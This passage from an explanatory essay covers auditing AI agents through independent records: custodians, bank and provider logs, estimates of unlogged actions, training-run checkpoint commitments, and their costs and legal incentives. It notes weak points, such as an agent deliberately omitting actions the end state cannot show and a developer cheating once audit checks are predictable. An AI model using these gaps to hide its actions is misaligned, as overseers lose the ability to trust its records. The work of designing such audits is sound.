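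Separate custodians and outside witnesses restore independence, as supporters of pairing may reply, but only for what happens after the shop writes the record. A custodian prevents the shop from rewriting last week's transcript, and witnesses prevent the custodian from showing different logs to different people, but none of them saw the refund itself. Emirdag's draft relies on gaps in the numbering to reveal suppressed records, but numbering cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

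A record can be independent when it is written only if someone other than the shop also observes the event. The bank is a good observer because it would have to falsify its own accounts to hide a refund. A custodian that depends on the shop's fees has more reason to overlook misconduct. Emirdag calls collusion between the company and the custodian "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system". Records from several services can reduce the risk. If Alice returned a coat, the courier and the warehouse should have records of it too.

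Two observers can still repeat the same error if they get their information from one source. Dai and colleagues tested this by changing the output of a failed software test to "passed" before it reached the model or the agent's record. The log of messages to the model then contained the same false result as the record. But their logging program had also recorded the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, which exposed all 11 false results.

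The company that supplies a model can be another observer. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the separate log exactly. The shop in the illustration has no such outside record because it runs the model itself, but this gives the auditor the weights she needs to replay its answers. A company therefore has to choose between an outside record of its model calls and an easy way to recompute them, unless the provider agrees to help with an audit.

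Independence also matters when records are lost by accident. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applies a method that biologists use to estimate wild animal populations. Suppose an agent's logs contain 240 actions. The *end state*, meaning the files, database entries and sent messages that remain afterwards, shows 195 actions, 180 of which are also in the logs. The logs therefore recorded 180 of those 195, or about 92%. If they recorded the same share of all actions, the total is about 240 ÷ 0.923, or 260. The two sources together contain 255 different actions, so about five are missing from both.

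Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions and cutting off the relays that carried two activity logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions were in no record. The method's 95% range contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs. Technical faults spoiled another 23 runs, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

Theodoro then left out the end state and used only the two activity logs. The range contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by an average of 54 actions out of roughly 330. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so they matched even though both were incomplete.

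The method offers no reassurance about deliberate concealment. It assumes that actions missing from the logs are as likely as any others to appear in the end state, but an agent that wanted to hide its actions would omit the ones that the end state could not show. In simulations where the logs lost a fifth more of those actions, the range contained the true value only 19% of the time, and the output gave no warning.

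Outside records have their own gaps. If an agent contacts no service, nobody issues a receipt. Figuera suggests that certain services could send signed "heartbeat" messages at fixed intervals, so that a missing message would be suspicious, but the company running the agent could block those too. The operator of a public log could also return ten of an agent's receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would pass every check. The auditor should therefore download the whole log and search it herself.

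### Training runs and weights

For a training run, the readable part would be the recipe, the engineers' dated notes and the reasons for any changes, with copies at the custodian. The commitments would cover the data and the checkpoints. Because a training run has no customer like Alice to hold a receipt, outside records would come from whoever rents out the chips or supplies the electricity.

*SciCheck* shows how to do this without storing every checkpoint. At the end of each *epoch*, or pass through the training data, the developer publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. A random value that appears afterwards selects the segments to check. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so storage never exceeds one epoch's checkpoints plus the selected segments. The auditor should not announce a fixed number of checks in advance, because the developer could then cheat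 undetected once the last check had been drawn.

The notes and the computation would then support each other. Suppose engineers record in their notes that they removed a set of medical questions from the training data on 3 March. A replay can show whether the run after that date used the reduced dataset, but not why they removed the questions. A note that the custodian received that day is better evidence of the reason than an explanation written after a scandal, although the engineers could still have lied.

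A model's weights are numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so the readable record has to describe the model. An outside tester could sign a report that includes the fingerprint of the exact file it tested. Anyone could then check that the report and the company's published commitment refer to the same file. The custodian might hold a copy of the weights for later tests, but that would give thieves a second place to steal them from. A developer may reasonably prefer to keep the only copy and let auditors test it on site.

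This pairing is weaker than the shop's, where a bank statement can contradict a transcript about the same payment. A test report can't show whether anyone altered the weights, and a fingerprint can't show whether the report is right.

### What would it cost, and who would pay?

The cryptography requires little processor time or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a 467-byte receipt. A million receipts a day would take less than eight minutes of processor time and 467 megabytes of storage. Dai and colleagues' separate log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the log kept every version. It needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the records.

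The human work would cost more. Reading 299 conversations takes about 25 hours, and the shop would also have to pay a custodian, negotiate access to the bank's records and fix whatever the audit found. Even if nobody has falsified it, the log of a large agent system will contain many harmless mismatches, and somebody has to investigate them.

Confidentiality may be a greater obstacle than cost. The custodian would hold customers' addresses, complaints and perhaps card numbers, which would attract attackers. Emirdag's draft would let the shop replace a sensitive field with its hash before signing the record, so that someone with the original could later prove what the field contained. But the shop would choose what to remove, and could remove the evidence. The draft specifies an ordinary hash, which would let an attacker confirm guesses about a short field, so the shop should add a secret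 salt.

Encrypting the transcripts seems safer. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of every event and lets the key holder decrypt events one at a time. The shop could split the key among itself, the custodian and the auditor so that any two of them could decrypt an event together, as in the scheme for election trustees.

Services currently have little incentive to adopt such schemes. Figuera says that in 2026 "they wouldn't" issue receipts, because no law, customer or business partner demands it. Nobody had adopted the protocol when Figuera described it in May. Emirdag's proposal is an individual's draft from April that was due to expire in October. STAR-Vote found no builder even with a county's backing.

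A legal requirement could change this. Zhao and colleagues note that the EU's postponed logging duties do not specify who should write the records, and want standards to name a second writer for every type of important action. Emirdag expects the first customers to be firms that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Lawsuits may create demand sooner. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for specialists in legal evidence, points out that courts were already ruling on AI prompts in 2026, while the logging duties were still on hold.

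Figuera's most practical suggestion is to let an agent's payment go through only if the service has issued a receipt. Banks and payment companies have a reason to want this, because they may bear the loss when an agent pays the wrong person. Business customers can also press for better records. Zhao and colleagues advise them to ask vendors which records the agent does not write, and whether their own auditors can obtain them.

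The shop can begin before any of this exists. Its bank already keeps a statement of every refund, which the auditor can request directly from the bank. The statement is useful because the shop did not write it, even though it has no Merkle proof and the bank may not have signed it.
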